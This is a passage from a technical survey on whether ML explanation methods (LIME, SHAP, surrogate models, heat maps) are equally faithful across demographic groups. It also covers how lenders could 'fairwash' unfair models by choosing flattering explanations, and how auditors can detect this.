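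Ten numbers can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. In two of these, every number in one group is higher than every number in the other, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The next possible values are 0.016, 0.032 and 0.056. Because no p-value can fall between 0.032 and 0.056, a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 3.2 percent of the time when the groups do not differ. Chance alone would therefore produce about five significant results, well below the 30 found. But the comparisons share datasets and models, so false positives may cluster, and the 25 extra results are weaker evidence than 25 independent findings would be.

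Each test also compares only five averages per group, one per run, so a tiny gap is significant if the runs barely differ from each other, and a large gap can fail the test if they differ a lot. The 18.5 percent therefore measures how often the gap between groups was large relative to the variation between runs, not how many people received a worse explanation. Dai and colleagues found gaps more often when the model was complex and highly non-linear, which fits the larger gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues found for neural networks.

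### Why SHAP passed one audit and failed the other

In the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, SHAP had a fidelity of 100 percent and no gap between groups on any dataset, but in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* it was one of the two worst explainers. Both results are correct, because the audits tested different parts of the explanation.

SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output, so a fidelity score based on their total is perfect for every person, and therefore for every group. That score doesn't measure whether each feature received the right share. In the loan example from the first section, income received 22.5 points and debts received minus 7.5. Swapping the two numbers would leave the total and the fidelity score unchanged, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that debts helped and income hurt.

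Dai and colleagues examined the individual shares, checking whether the top features were the right ones, whether the list of top features changed from run to run, and how long it was. SHAP can do worse for one group on all of these while its totals remain perfect. Software only approximates the contributions, so an error in one can cancel an error in another. Integrated Gradients attributions also have a fixed total, the difference between the model's outputs for the real and the neutral input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients had the most gaps in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, yet both would look faultless to an auditor who checked only the sum.

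SHAP also loses its perfect score when an explanation leaves out features, as explanations for the public usually do. If the lender in the loan example shows only the largest contribution, the explanation adds up to 72.5 percent (the base value of 50 plus 22.5) instead of the model's 65. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features on MIMIC, SHAP showed clear gaps between the sexes. LIME's gaps also tended to grow as the number of features fell.

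SHAP can score poorly on the overlap measure even when its explanations are correct. For a linear score with independent features, a feature's SHAP contribution is its weight multiplied by the person's value minus the average. Suppose income and debts are standardized and have weights of 3 and minus 2. An applicant with an average income and debts one unit above average gets a contribution of zero for income and minus 2 for debts. SHAP ranks debts first, while the model's weights rank income first. SHAP has correctly described what sets this applicant apart, but its top feature still counts as a miss. If women's incomes were closer to the average than men's, women would get lower overlap scores even if all their explanations were right. This weakness affects only the overlap measure, so it cannot account for SHAP's gap in sparsity on the student data.

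### Gender gaps in explanations of language models

The 2022 audits covered only tables with at most a few dozen features. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on text. It used five language models: BERT, a compressed version called TinyBERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large, and FairBERTa, whose developers trained it on text with altered gender words to reduce bias. The models have between 14 million and 355 million parameters, far fewer than today's chatbots, and they classified sentences instead of writing replies. The six explainers were LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, a plain gradient method, and variants of the two gradient methods that multiply the result by the input.

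Two of the four datasets come from *GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2024). They contain 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", and the classifier has to identify the gender of the whole sentence or of its subject. For the third dataset, Dhaini and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,675 pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to recognise whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype. The fourth is COMPAS, data on US defendants that Dhaini's team rewrote as short strings of text.

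They scored each explanation with seven metrics. Four concern fidelity, which researchers on language usually call faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when one deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those words, and a small drop is good. Deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, so the team added "soft" versions of both metrics, which blank out part of each word's numerical representation in proportion to its importance. Two metrics describe how concentrated the explanation is on a few words. The last, sensitivity, is the largest relative change in the explanation $\Phi$ of a model $f$ that a small change to the input can cause:

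$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = \max_{\|x-y\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|}{\|\Phi(f,x)\|}$$

where $r$ is the size of the change allowed. This is a worst-case version of the stability that Dai and colleagues measured.

Scores for male and female sentences differed significantly in 3,647 of 5,040 tests, or 72.4 percent, where chance alone would produce about 250. In 54.8 percent of all tests, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a small effect. The 72.4 percent is not comparable with the 18.5 percent in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, because that paper used the Mann-Whitney test on five averages, while Dhaini and colleagues used it on the scores of individual sentences. The 54.8 percent is more informative than the 72.4 percent because, with about 320 test sentences of each gender in the *GECOBench* data, a difference of roughly a sixth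 of a standard deviation is enough for significance.

The explainers differed less from one another than in the 2022 audit. The share of tests with a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations ranged from 49 percent for Integrated Gradients to 60 percent for the variant that multiplies Integrated Gradients by the input, with SHAP at 59 percent and LIME at 57 percent. Integrated Gradients had the fewest gaps here but the most in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, so a developer cannot assume that an explainer that does well on one kind of data will do well on another.

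Gaps were most frequent when the model's task was to predict gender. On the *GECOBench* sentences, more than 95 percent of the tests were significant with the soft metrics, which fade words instead of deleting them. That share fell below 40 percent on COMPAS and below 20 percent on the stereotype sentences, where gender matters less directly to the answer. With the ordinary versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which delete words, the share fell much less, to 63 percent on COMPAS and 71.5 percent on the stereotype sentences. An auditor could therefore report frequent or rare gaps in the same explanations, depending on which type of metric they used.

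RoBERTa-large had few gaps on COMPAS, and Dhaini and colleagues suggest from this that larger models may have fewer gaps. But they also report that the model had a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1 in every COMPAS run, which means it gave everyone the same answer. There is little to explain in such a model, so its low number of gaps is not evidence about the effect of size.

To test whether biased training data caused the gaps, Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the *GECOBench* sentences alone. These sentences are perfectly balanced because each pair is identical once the gender words are masked. More than 80 percent of the tests were still significant, and the researchers conclude that the explainers themselves contribute to the gaps.

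The experiment makes biased data an unlikely cause, but the model could still treat the two genders differently. Suppose it learns to answer "female" when it finds a female word and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" from a sentence then changes the answer, but deleting "he" does not. An explanation that highlights the gender word in both sentences would score high on comprehensiveness for the female sentence and near zero for the male one, even though the explainer treated both alike. Equal accuracy does not exclude this possibility, because the rule gives the right answer for both genders. This account fits the team's findings that female sentences scored higher on soft comprehensiveness and that, for a given model, the gaps in faithfulness often had the same direction whichever explainer they used.

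Other results suggest that differences between groups can come from the explainers. For RoBERTa-large on the first *GECOBench* task, how strongly LIME and SHAP concentrated their weights on a few words differed significantly between male and female sentences in all five runs. The plain gradient method and Integrated Gradients, applied to the same models and sentences, showed no such difference in any run.

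The two sentences in each *GECOBench* pair differ only in their gender words, so one can also test an explanation more directly by checking whether it highlights those words, much as Dai and colleagues compared explanations with known weights. Wilming and colleagues found that correctness by this standard varied between explainers and depended on how much of BERT they had retrained, and that gender bias left in the model lowered it. Most real texts have no known correct explanation, so a moderator who wants to know why a model flagged a post has only the indirect metrics, with the ambiguity just described.

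### Heat maps across skin tones

The same problem arises with medical images, where the stakes are higher. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?*, a 2026 study of models that classify skin conditions, tested Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Both overlay the photograph with a heat map of the regions most important to the model's diagnosis. A dermatologist can use it to check whether the model looked at the lesion or at something irrelevant, such as a ruler beside it. The study compared two large pretrained vision models, the general-purpose DINOv3 and the dermatology-specific PanDerm.

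It defines an Explanation Faithfulness Gap, the difference in faithfulness between skin-tone groups, and measures faithfulness with two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those the heat map marks as most important, and plots the model's confidence as it falls. If the heat map is good, confidence falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts without the image and adds pixels in the same order. Confidence should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

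For DINOv3, the gap between skin tones was significant, but the group with better explanations by the deletion test had worse ones by the insertion test. One possible reason is that both scores depend on how confident the model is about the original photograph. If DINOv3 is less confident about lesions on darker skin, both curves will tend to run lower for those photographs, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score even if the heat maps are equally good. A hospital that ran only one of the two tests on DINOv3 would report a clear disadvantage for one group of patients and might misidentify which group was disadvantaged.

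PanDerm showed no significant gap in its explanations, and its accuracy also varied less between skin tones. This gives a hospital choosing between the two models a reason to prefer PanDerm. But finding no significant difference does not prove that the explanations are equally good, especially if the data include few photographs of some skin tones.

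## How the two properties are related

A surrogate can copy a lender's model less well for women than for men and still show accurately how fairly the model treats them, or copy it equally well for both groups and hide the model's unfairness. Balagopalan and colleagues argue for measuring fidelity gaps on the grounds that a surrogate with such a gap misrepresents the model's fairness, and they support this link with a theorem. The theorem is correct, but it concerns signed error, in which opposite mistakes cancel, whereas fidelity scores usually count every mistake, so it does not rule out either case.

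### The theorem

Let $B(x)$ be the model's output for a person and $E(x)$ the surrogate's. The signed error is $e(x) = E(x) - B(x)$, which is positive when the surrogate is more favourable than the model. A bar marks an average over men ($m$) or women ($w$). Since $E(x) = B(x) + e(x)$ for everyone,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gap}(E) &= \bar{E}_m - \bar{E}_w \\
&= (\bar{B}_m + \bar{e}_m) - (\bar{B}_w + \bar{e}_w) \\
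&= \text{gap}(B) + (\bar{e}_m - \bar{e}_w)
\end{aligned}
$$

The surrogate's demographic parity gap equals the model's gap plus the difference between the groups' mean signed errors. The lender's published tree from the first section approved 52 percent of men and 49 percent of women, while the model approved 60 percent and 40 percent. The tree's mean signed error was −8 points for men and +9 points for women, and the difference of −17 points reduces the gap from 20 points to 3.

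This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues justify the step $E(x) = B(x) + e(x)$ by pointing out that the explainer trains the surrogate to imitate the model, but the step does not depend on this. They also checked the theorem on real surrogates and found a perfect correlation between the two sides, but arithmetic guarantees that result, so the check only tests the software.

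The identity also covers local explainers such as LIME, if $E(x)$ is the output that each person's own surrogate gives for them. The outputs can be probabilities or yes-or-no decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues describe equal mean signed errors as a sufficient condition for accurate portrayal. The identity shows that it is also necessary, because if the groups' mean signed errors differ by 5 points, the surrogate misstates the gap by 5 points.

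### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

When the outputs are yes-or-no decisions, a surrogate can disagree with the model in two ways. It can approve someone the model refuses, a wrong approval, or refuse someone the model approves, a wrong refusal. "Wrong" here means only that the surrogate departs from the model, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Let $a$ be the share of a group that receives a wrong approval and $r$ the share that receives a wrong refusal. Then, for each group,

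$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - (a + r), \qquad \bar{e} = a - r$$

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals both lower a surrogate's fidelity to the model, but they distort its portrayal of the model's approval rate only when one kind outnumbers the other. If a surrogate approves 15 women in 100 whom the model refuses and refuses 15 whom the model approves, its fidelity for women is only 70 percent, yet it approves as many women as the model does.

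Researchers who use classifiers to count things know this effect well. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that labels 1,500 items, 1,000 of which are actually positive. It misses 170 positives and labels 170 negatives as positive. These errors cancel out, so it counts exactly 1,000 positives even though its accuracy is 77 percent.

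Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) deliberately use the same effect in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*. They consider a bank that does not record its applicants' race and has to use other information to estimate how many of the approved and refused applicants belong to each group. Two of their methods estimated the demographic parity gap precisely, even though they were poor at identifying any one person's race. Fabris and colleagues count this inaccuracy about individuals as an advantage because it protects privacy, but it is a drawback in an explanation, since a rejected applicant needs a correct account of her own case.

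The two measures coincide when all the surrogate's errors in both groups run in the same direction. No errors cancel out, so the difference in fidelity between the groups is the same size as the distortion of the parity gap. For example, a surrogate whose only errors are wrongly approving 2 percent of men and 12 percent of women has a fidelity gap of 10 points and misstates the parity gap by 10 points.

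### How much a faithful surrogate can hide

Fidelity still limits the distortion. A group's mean signed error cannot be larger than its rate of disagreement, $d = a + r$, so

$$|\text{gap}(E) - \text{gap}(B)| = |\bar{e}_m - \bar{e}_w| \le |\bar{e}_m| + |\bar{e}_w| \le d_m + d_w$$

The distortion is at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. A surrogate with 95 percent fidelity in both groups can therefore hide a 10-point gap, as the single-threshold surrogate described earlier did. It reached the limit because all its errors were wrong approvals in one group and wrong refusals in the other. A lender relying on fidelity alone would need about 99 percent fidelity for both men and women to guarantee a distortion of at most 2 points.

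The guarantee is weaker if the lender publishes only the surrogate's overall fidelity. Yan and Zhang (2022) proved in *Active Fairness Auditing* that if two models disagree on a share $\alpha$ of all people, their parity gaps differ by at most $\alpha/p$, where $p$ is the smaller group's share of the population. With 95 percent overall fidelity, the limit is 10 percentage points when the groups are equal in size, 18.5 points when the smaller group is 27 percent of the population, and 50 points when it is 10 percent. In the last case, all the disagreement could fall within the smaller group, and the surrogate would then give the wrong model decision for half of its members.

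Fidelity figures for each group would have helped the consumer organisation that relied on the lender's tree. Suppose the tree agreed with the model on 92 percent of men and 91 percent of women, the highest figures consistent with its approval rates. The tree showed men ahead by 3 points, but the disagreement rates add up to 17 points. The model's true gap could therefore lie anywhere from 14 points in favour of women to 20 points in favour of men, so the organisation would have had no reason to drop its complaint.

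The same inequality gives the minimum disagreement a surrogate needs to conceal a given gap. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states a related result for models that predict real outcomes. If a model satisfies demographic parity but the groups' true rates differ, its error in at least one group is at least half that difference. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) also proves a lower limit on the combined error. The argument applies to surrogates if the black box's decisions replace the true outcomes. For example, if a model has a 20-point gap between men and women, a surrogate that shows no gap must disagree with the model on at least 10 percent of men or 10 percent of women.

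Hiding a gap between groups may reduce a surrogate's overall fidelity only slightly. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the surrogate hides a 20-point gap in approval rates by approving 20 women whom the model rejects. It still agrees with the model on 980 of the 1,000 applicants, or 98 percent.

An auditor who can query the model can measure the gap between two groups' approval rates without a faithful copy of the model. Yan and Zhang describe the simplest method, which is to draw random people from each group, record the model's decisions and subtract one approval rate from the other. Halving the error takes a sample about four times as large, but the sample size needed does not depend on how complicated the model is. This method can estimate the gap quite precisely, but it does not explain why the model refused any particular person.

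### Four surrogates of one model

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The table compares four surrogates of this model.

| Surrogate | Errors for men | Errors for women | Fidelity, men / women | Approved, men / women | Gap shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 wrong refusals | 10 wrong approvals | 90% / 90% | 50 / 50 | 0 |
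| 2 | none | 15 wrong approvals, 15 wrong refusals | 100% / 70% | 60 / 40 | 20 points |
| 3 | none | 20 wrong approvals | 100% / 80% | 60 / 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 wrong approvals, 5 wrong refusals | 5 wrong approvals, 5 wrong refusals | 90% / 90% | 60 / 40 | 20 points |

Surrogate 1 has equal explanation quality, measured by fidelity, but makes the model look fairer than it is. Surrogate 2 shows the model's parity gap exactly, although it disagrees with the model on 30 of the women and none of the men. Surrogate 3 lacks both properties, and surrogate 4 has both.

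Auditing fidelity by group cannot distinguish surrogate 1 from surrogate 4, because both score 90 percent for men and 90 percent for women. A surrogate of this model with those scores could show any parity gap from 0 to 40 points. Auditing the parity gap cannot distinguish surrogate 2 from surrogate 4, and would miss the 15 women whom the model refused but who met the lender's rules according to surrogate 2.

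The accurate portrayal in surrogate 2 also depends on the share of women the model approves. Dos Reis and colleagues show that opposite errors cancel only at a particular rate of positive cases, and that the counting error grows in proportion to the distance from that rate. Surrogate 2 wrongly refuses 15 of the 40 women the model approves (37.5 percent) and wrongly approves 15 of the 60 it refuses (25 percent). Suppose that next year's female applicants have better credit records, so the same model approves 60 of 100. If the surrogate's two error rates stay the same, it will wrongly refuse 22.5 women on average and wrongly approve 10, for a total of 47.5 approvals. The model now approves men and women at the same rate, but the surrogate shows a gap of 12.5 points. An explanation that passed the group criterion one year would show a nonexistent gap the next, even though neither the model nor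 the surrogate had changed.

### Accurate by one metric and wrong by another

Surrogate 2 portrays demographic parity correctly, but it may misrepresent equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. Suppose 80 of the men and 50 of the women would repay, and the model approves 56 of those men and 35 of those women. The approval rate is 70 percent in both groups, so the model satisfies equal opportunity.

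Suppose surrogate 2's 15 wrong refusals are all for women who would repay, and its 15 wrong approvals are all for women who would not. It then approves only 20 of the 50 creditworthy women. It still shows the correct parity gap of 20 points, but its equal-opportunity rates are 70 percent for men and 40 percent for women. An auditor who used it to check equal opportunity would report a 30-point gap that the model does not have.

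Balagopalan and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for equal opportunity when the signed errors are averaged only over people whose true outcome is positive. Among creditworthy applicants, surrogate 2's mean signed error is 0 for men and −30 points for women, which accounts for the false gap. The wrong approvals fall outside this group, so they no longer offset the wrong refusals.

The opposite can happen with surrogate 3. If its 20 wrong approvals all go to women who would not repay, the approval rate of creditworthy women stays at 70 percent. The surrogate then matches the model on equal opportunity but shows none of the model's parity gap.

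Some criteria do not fit the theorem. Fabris and colleagues list one that compares, across groups, the share of approved applicants who turn out to merit approval. The model approves 60 men, of whom 56 would repay (93 percent), and 40 women, of whom 35 would (88 percent). Surrogate 2 also approves 40 women, but only 20 of them would repay, so its shares are 93 percent for men and 50 percent for women. Subtracting one group's average error from the other's does not give this distortion, because the surrogate changes which people the criterion compares.

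Even two measures of the same selection rates can disagree. Yan and Zhang cite the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a model selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 84 percent. A surrogate that rejects 15 of the people the model selects in each group selects 35 men and 27 women. The gap is 8 points in both cases, but the surrogate's ratio is 77 percent, so the surrogate makes the model appear to break a rule that it satisfies. An explanation can therefore be called accurate only with respect to a stated metric.

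### Signed error and fidelity in published results

Balagopalan and colleagues also measured signed error in their audit. The table shows some of those results, in percentage points, beside the fidelity gaps in matching predictions. The signed-error gap is the difference between groups in mean signed error.

| Explainer, model and dataset | Model's parity gap | Fidelity gap | Signed-error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
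| LIME, neural network, Adult | 16.1 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| LIME, logistic regression, Adult | 17.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Decision tree, logistic regression, MIMIC | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Decision tree, logistic regression, reoffending | 22.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

On the Adult dataset, LIME's fidelity differed between the sexes far more for the neural network than for the logistic regression, but its signed-error gap was smaller for the neural network. A developer who compared fidelity gaps would conclude that LIME treats the sexes more equally when it explains the logistic regression, even though it portrays the neural network's parity gap more accurately. In the reoffending data, the decision tree's fidelity was almost identical for the two racial groups, but its signed-error gap was 1.2 points.

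Across the three datasets with two groups, the signed-error gap never exceeded 2.0 points for LIME, the additive model or the decision tree. By this measure, all three portrayed the models' parity gaps fairly well. Two points matter little for a model with a parity gap of 22 points, but they matter a lot for the logistic regression on MIMIC, whose gap was only 1.4 points. If the two figures are on the same scale, the tree's error was larger than the gap it was supposed to show.

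The contrast between 20.6 and 0.8 needs care because the two figures are based on different outputs. The fidelity gap depends on the 0.5 cut-off, whereas LIME's signed error is calculated from the scores themselves. Suppose the model gives 20 men in 100 a score of 0.51 and the surrogate gives them 0.49, while all other scores match. The men's average score changes by only 0.4 points, but 20 of them fall below the cut-off, so the parity gap in yes-or-no predictions changes by 20 points.

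*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) analyses the same discrepancy in the training of fair models. Engineers often replace yes-or-no decisions with a smoother function of the score, which is easier to optimise. The paper finds that parity measured on the replacement function differs from parity in the decisions unless that function is itself a yes-or-no step.

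The figure of 0.8 thus shows that LIME portrayed the difference in average scores well, but not necessarily the difference in decisions. If all the mismatched predictions had erred in the same direction, the distortion in decisions would have equalled the fidelity gap of 20.6 points, which is more than the neural network's whole parity gap.

The Adult figure of 0.8 is uncertain because LIME fits a linear regression, so some of its scores fall below 0 or above 1. Balagopalan and colleagues left these scores as they were, but report that clipping them to between 0 and 1 changed the mean signed error by up to 0.8 points. A change that large could double the Adult figure or reduce it to zero, but would not bring it close to 20.6.

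### Why improving one property may not improve the other

If fidelity is perfect, meaning the surrogate gives the same output as the model for everyone, both properties must hold. There are no errors to distribute between groups, and every fairness metric has the same value for the surrogate as for the model. This guarantee covers only the people in the test and only quality measured by matching outputs. It does not extend to explanations that list features. For these, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* found gaps between groups with SHAP, even though SHAP's totals match the model's outputs exactly.

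Even when a model is fair, its explanations may lack either property. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The surrogate copies its decisions for men exactly, but refuses 15 women the model approved and approves 15 it refused. The surrogate still approves 50 women, so it correctly portrays the model as fair, but it is less accurate for women. If its only errors were instead to refuse 10 women the model approved, it would still be less accurate for women, and it would also make the model look unfair by approving only 40 of them. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that studies have found unequal explanations even for fair models.

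When fidelity is imperfect, a developer can improve one property at the expense of the other. Surrogate 3 matches the model on all the men and 80 percent of the women, but hides the model's 20-point gap. Adding 20 wrong refusals among the women would restore the correct gap but cut fidelity for women from 80 to 60 percent. Adding them among the men instead would equalise fidelity at 80 percent, but the surrogate would then approve 40 men and 60 women, making a model that favours men by 20 points appear to favour women by 20.

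Dai and colleagues' modified LIME penalises imitation error and fairness mismatch separately. For surrogate 2, the mismatch term would be zero, so only the imitation term could lead the method to a better account of the women. That term adds up the error over altered copies of an applicant without comparing groups, so it gives no particular weight to equal quality. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) also treats a surrogate's fidelity and its apparent unfairness as separate objectives, and shows which combinations of the two a surrogate can achieve.

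Raising fidelity in every group lowers the limit on distortion, but the actual distortion can still grow. Surrogate 4 makes five wrong approvals and five wrong refusals in each group, so it shows the correct gap of 20 points. If a developer corrects its wrong refusals among men and its wrong approvals among women, fidelity rises from 90 to 95 percent in both groups, but the surrogate then approves 65 men and 35 women, a gap of 30 points.

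## How a misleading explanation can be chosen, and how it can be detected

A lender whose model favours men by 20 points may find many surrogates that copy the model about equally well. Some will show the whole gap and others almost none of it. If the lender decides which one to publish, it has a reason to pick the one that looks fairest. Presenting an explanation chosen or built to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. Auditors can detect some cases, but their chances depend heavily on what the company lets them see.

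### Choosing the most flattering surrogate

The term comes from *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019). The paper starts from a loophole in European data-protection law, which calls for explanations of important automated decisions but does not specify what makes one valid. The researchers imagined a group of people who suspect discrimination and demand a single explanation for all the decisions made about them. The black box was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the surrogates were short lists of if-then rules. The team picked the rule list with the highest fidelity among those that showed at most half of the model's parity gap.

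| Dataset | Model's parity gap | Surrogate's parity gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditor who required 90 percent fidelity would reject the reoffending surrogate but accept the one for Adult. Checking the importance of the protected attribute would not help. Aïvodji and colleagues used a tool to rank features by their influence on a model's predictions. On Adult, gender ranked second for the random forest and last for the surrogate. On the reoffending data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

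Explanations for single applicants were even easier to manipulate, because the surrogate has to match the model on only one decision. The Adult data included 2,634 women who received the unfavourable prediction and for whom the model's parity gap among similar people exceeded 5 points. For each of them, the team found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap among those similar people.

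The 2021 follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, covered four datasets, four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four fairness criteria. Logistic-regression surrogates showed less than half of the models' unfairness with a fidelity above 92 percent on Adult, 96 percent on bank-marketing data, 81 percent on the reoffending data and 90 percent on credit-card defaults. Surrogates trained without a limit on unfairness were only slightly more faithful. The credit-card result means little because those models had parity gaps of just 2 or 3 points. On the reoffending data the gaps were 24 to 28 points, so the surrogates understated them by at least 12 points.

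### New people and new models

An auditor could test a surrogate on people the company had not seen, but the 2021 study concludes that this check would miss most manipulated explanations. The 2019 experiments gave some support to the check, because a surrogate tailored to one group of complainants had slightly lower fidelity on new people. The 2021 study, however, found nearly the same trade-off between fidelity and apparent fairness on a separate test set. A company could also keep using the same surrogate to justify later decisions.

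Replacing the model does not reliably expose the surrogate either. On Adult, a surrogate that agreed with a neural network on 95 percent of people agreed with three other kinds of model on 93 to 95 percent. This example is weaker than it looks, because the surrogate needed to understate the gap between men's and women's false-positive rates only slightly. Its own gap could be up to 5 points, and the models' gaps were about 6. Models trained on the same data for the same task also tend to make similar decisions, so it is not surprising that one surrogate fits several of them.

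### The range of unfairness at a given fidelity

Since fidelity does not reveal manipulation, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* proposes measuring how much a company could understate its model's unfairness. The analyst considers all surrogates of one kind that reach a given fidelity and finds the lowest and highest unfairness among them. Suppose the lender's model has a 20-point gap, and decision trees with 95 percent fidelity show gaps between 17 and 22 points. The lender could then understate the gap by at most 3 points. If the trees' gaps ran from 11 to 25 points instead, the lender could publish a tree that showed a gap of only 11 points.

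The theoretical limit from the previous section (10 points at 95 percent overall fidelity, with groups of equal size) assumes that a surrogate can make any pattern of errors. A logistic regression or a shallow tree cannot produce every pattern, so its range may be narrower. The researchers computed this range for logistic regressions that explained neural networks. It was wider on Adult than on the reoffending data, which matched their finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult.

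A regulator could require lenders to publish this range next to the explanation. A wide range would show that the lender could have picked a flattering surrogate, but not that it did. A regulator with the data to compute the range could also measure the model's parity gap directly.

### Comparing errors between groups

Another approach is to look at where the surrogate departs from the model. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, use two rates for each group. Let $T$ be the share of people approved by the model whom the surrogate also approves, and $F$ the share of people refused by the model whom the surrogate approves. If the model approves a share $p$ of a group, the surrogate approves

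$$pT + (1-p)F$$

If $T$ and $F$ are the same for men and women, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

$$\text{gap}(E) = \text{gap}(B)\,(T - F)$$

Suppose the lender's model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and the surrogate has $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$ for both. The surrogate then approves 58 percent of men and 42 percent of women, a gap of 16 points instead of the model's 20. A surrogate that makes errors at the same rates in both groups understates the gap even when nobody has manipulated it.

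The paper goes too far in concluding that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated when the model is unfair. In the previous section, a surrogate with five wrong approvals and five wrong refusals in each group showed the 20-point gap exactly, even though its fidelity was only 90 percent. Its values of $T$ and $F$ differed slightly between men and women, and these differences offset the shrinkage. The derivation does explain why a surrogate built without intent to mislead may make its model look somewhat fairer than it is.

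The team's detector, FRAUD-Detect, lists four rates for each group, $C = (T,\; F,\; 1-F,\; 1-T)$, and measures how far the two lists diverge:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} C_{0,i} \log \frac{C_{0,i}}{C_{1,i}}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. It is zero when the two groups have identical rates. If $D$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector classifies the surrogate as fairwashed.

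Unlike fidelity, these rates separate wrong approvals from wrong refusals, so the detector can catch a surrogate that hides a gap despite equal fidelity. The previous section described two surrogates with 90 percent fidelity for both sexes. With men as group 0, $D$ is about 0.02 for the surrogate that spread its errors evenly. It is infinite for the one that wrongly refused 10 men and wrongly approved 10 women, because that surrogate never refuses a woman whom the model approves, so the formula divides by zero.

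However, $D$ alone does not show which way the explanation is wrong. A surrogate that wrongly approved 10 men and wrongly refused 10 women would also have a very high $D$, but it would exaggerate the gap to 40 points. The surrogate with 15 errors of each kind among the women and none among the men scores 0.76, although it shows the parity gap exactly. The surrogate with $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$ for everyone scores zero but hides 4 of the 20 points. An auditor should therefore also read the rates themselves and compare the two parity gaps.

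In the experiments, stronger fairwashing generally came with higher divergence. For decision trees that explained a random forest on the reoffending data, halving the surrogate's parity gap quadrupled $D$. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested the detector against a company that knows about it and looks for a surrogate that stays below the threshold. For one model with a parity gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate that showed no gap could pass at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the lowest gap that could pass was 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half of the model's gap.

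A strict threshold also flags surrogates that hide very little. For the same model and kind of surrogate, $D$ averaged 0.101 at the lightest level of manipulation the team tabulated, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag roughly half of those surrogates. On the bank-marketing data, $D$ for decision trees explaining the same type of model averaged 0.035 under light manipulation and 0.034 under heavier manipulation, so no threshold could separate the two. The models there had gaps of only 7 to 10 points, so there was less to hide.

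FRAUD-Detect does not need access to the lender's model. The complainants supply their own data and the decisions they received, and the auditor runs the surrogate on the same people. In the experiments, the complainants were a random sixth of each dataset. Real complainants would mostly be people the lender had refused, so the auditor would have few approved applicants to estimate $T$ from. The auditor could also use the same decisions to compute the model's parity gap among the complainants. The researchers object that innocent design choices can cause a mismatch between this gap and the surrogate's, but their own results suggest that the divergence only partly separates innocent from deliberate distortion.

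### Models built to mislead the explainer

A company can also tamper with the model instead of the explanation. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Such explanations can also score well on some quality measures. For example, the prediction gap described earlier is calculated by artificially changing an applicant's features, so it depends on how the model treats unrealistic cases.

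Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a test that uses only real cases. It finds the people most similar to the applicant on only the features that the explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about the applicant. If the model decides by race and the explanation names an irrelevant feature, the prediction will often be wrong. The test detected this kind of manipulation in every case the researchers tried. It might do worse if the explanation names a close stand-in for race. If postcode nearly determines race in the data, an explanation that names postcode will predict the decisions almost as well as one that names race.

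### Cherry-picked counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income. Several may be true for the same applicant, and the company can choose among them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that claims to prefer explanations with few changes. It tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man, although that explanation involves only one change. The explanation she receives is true, and she may even get the loan by acting on it, but she does not learn that her gender counted against her.

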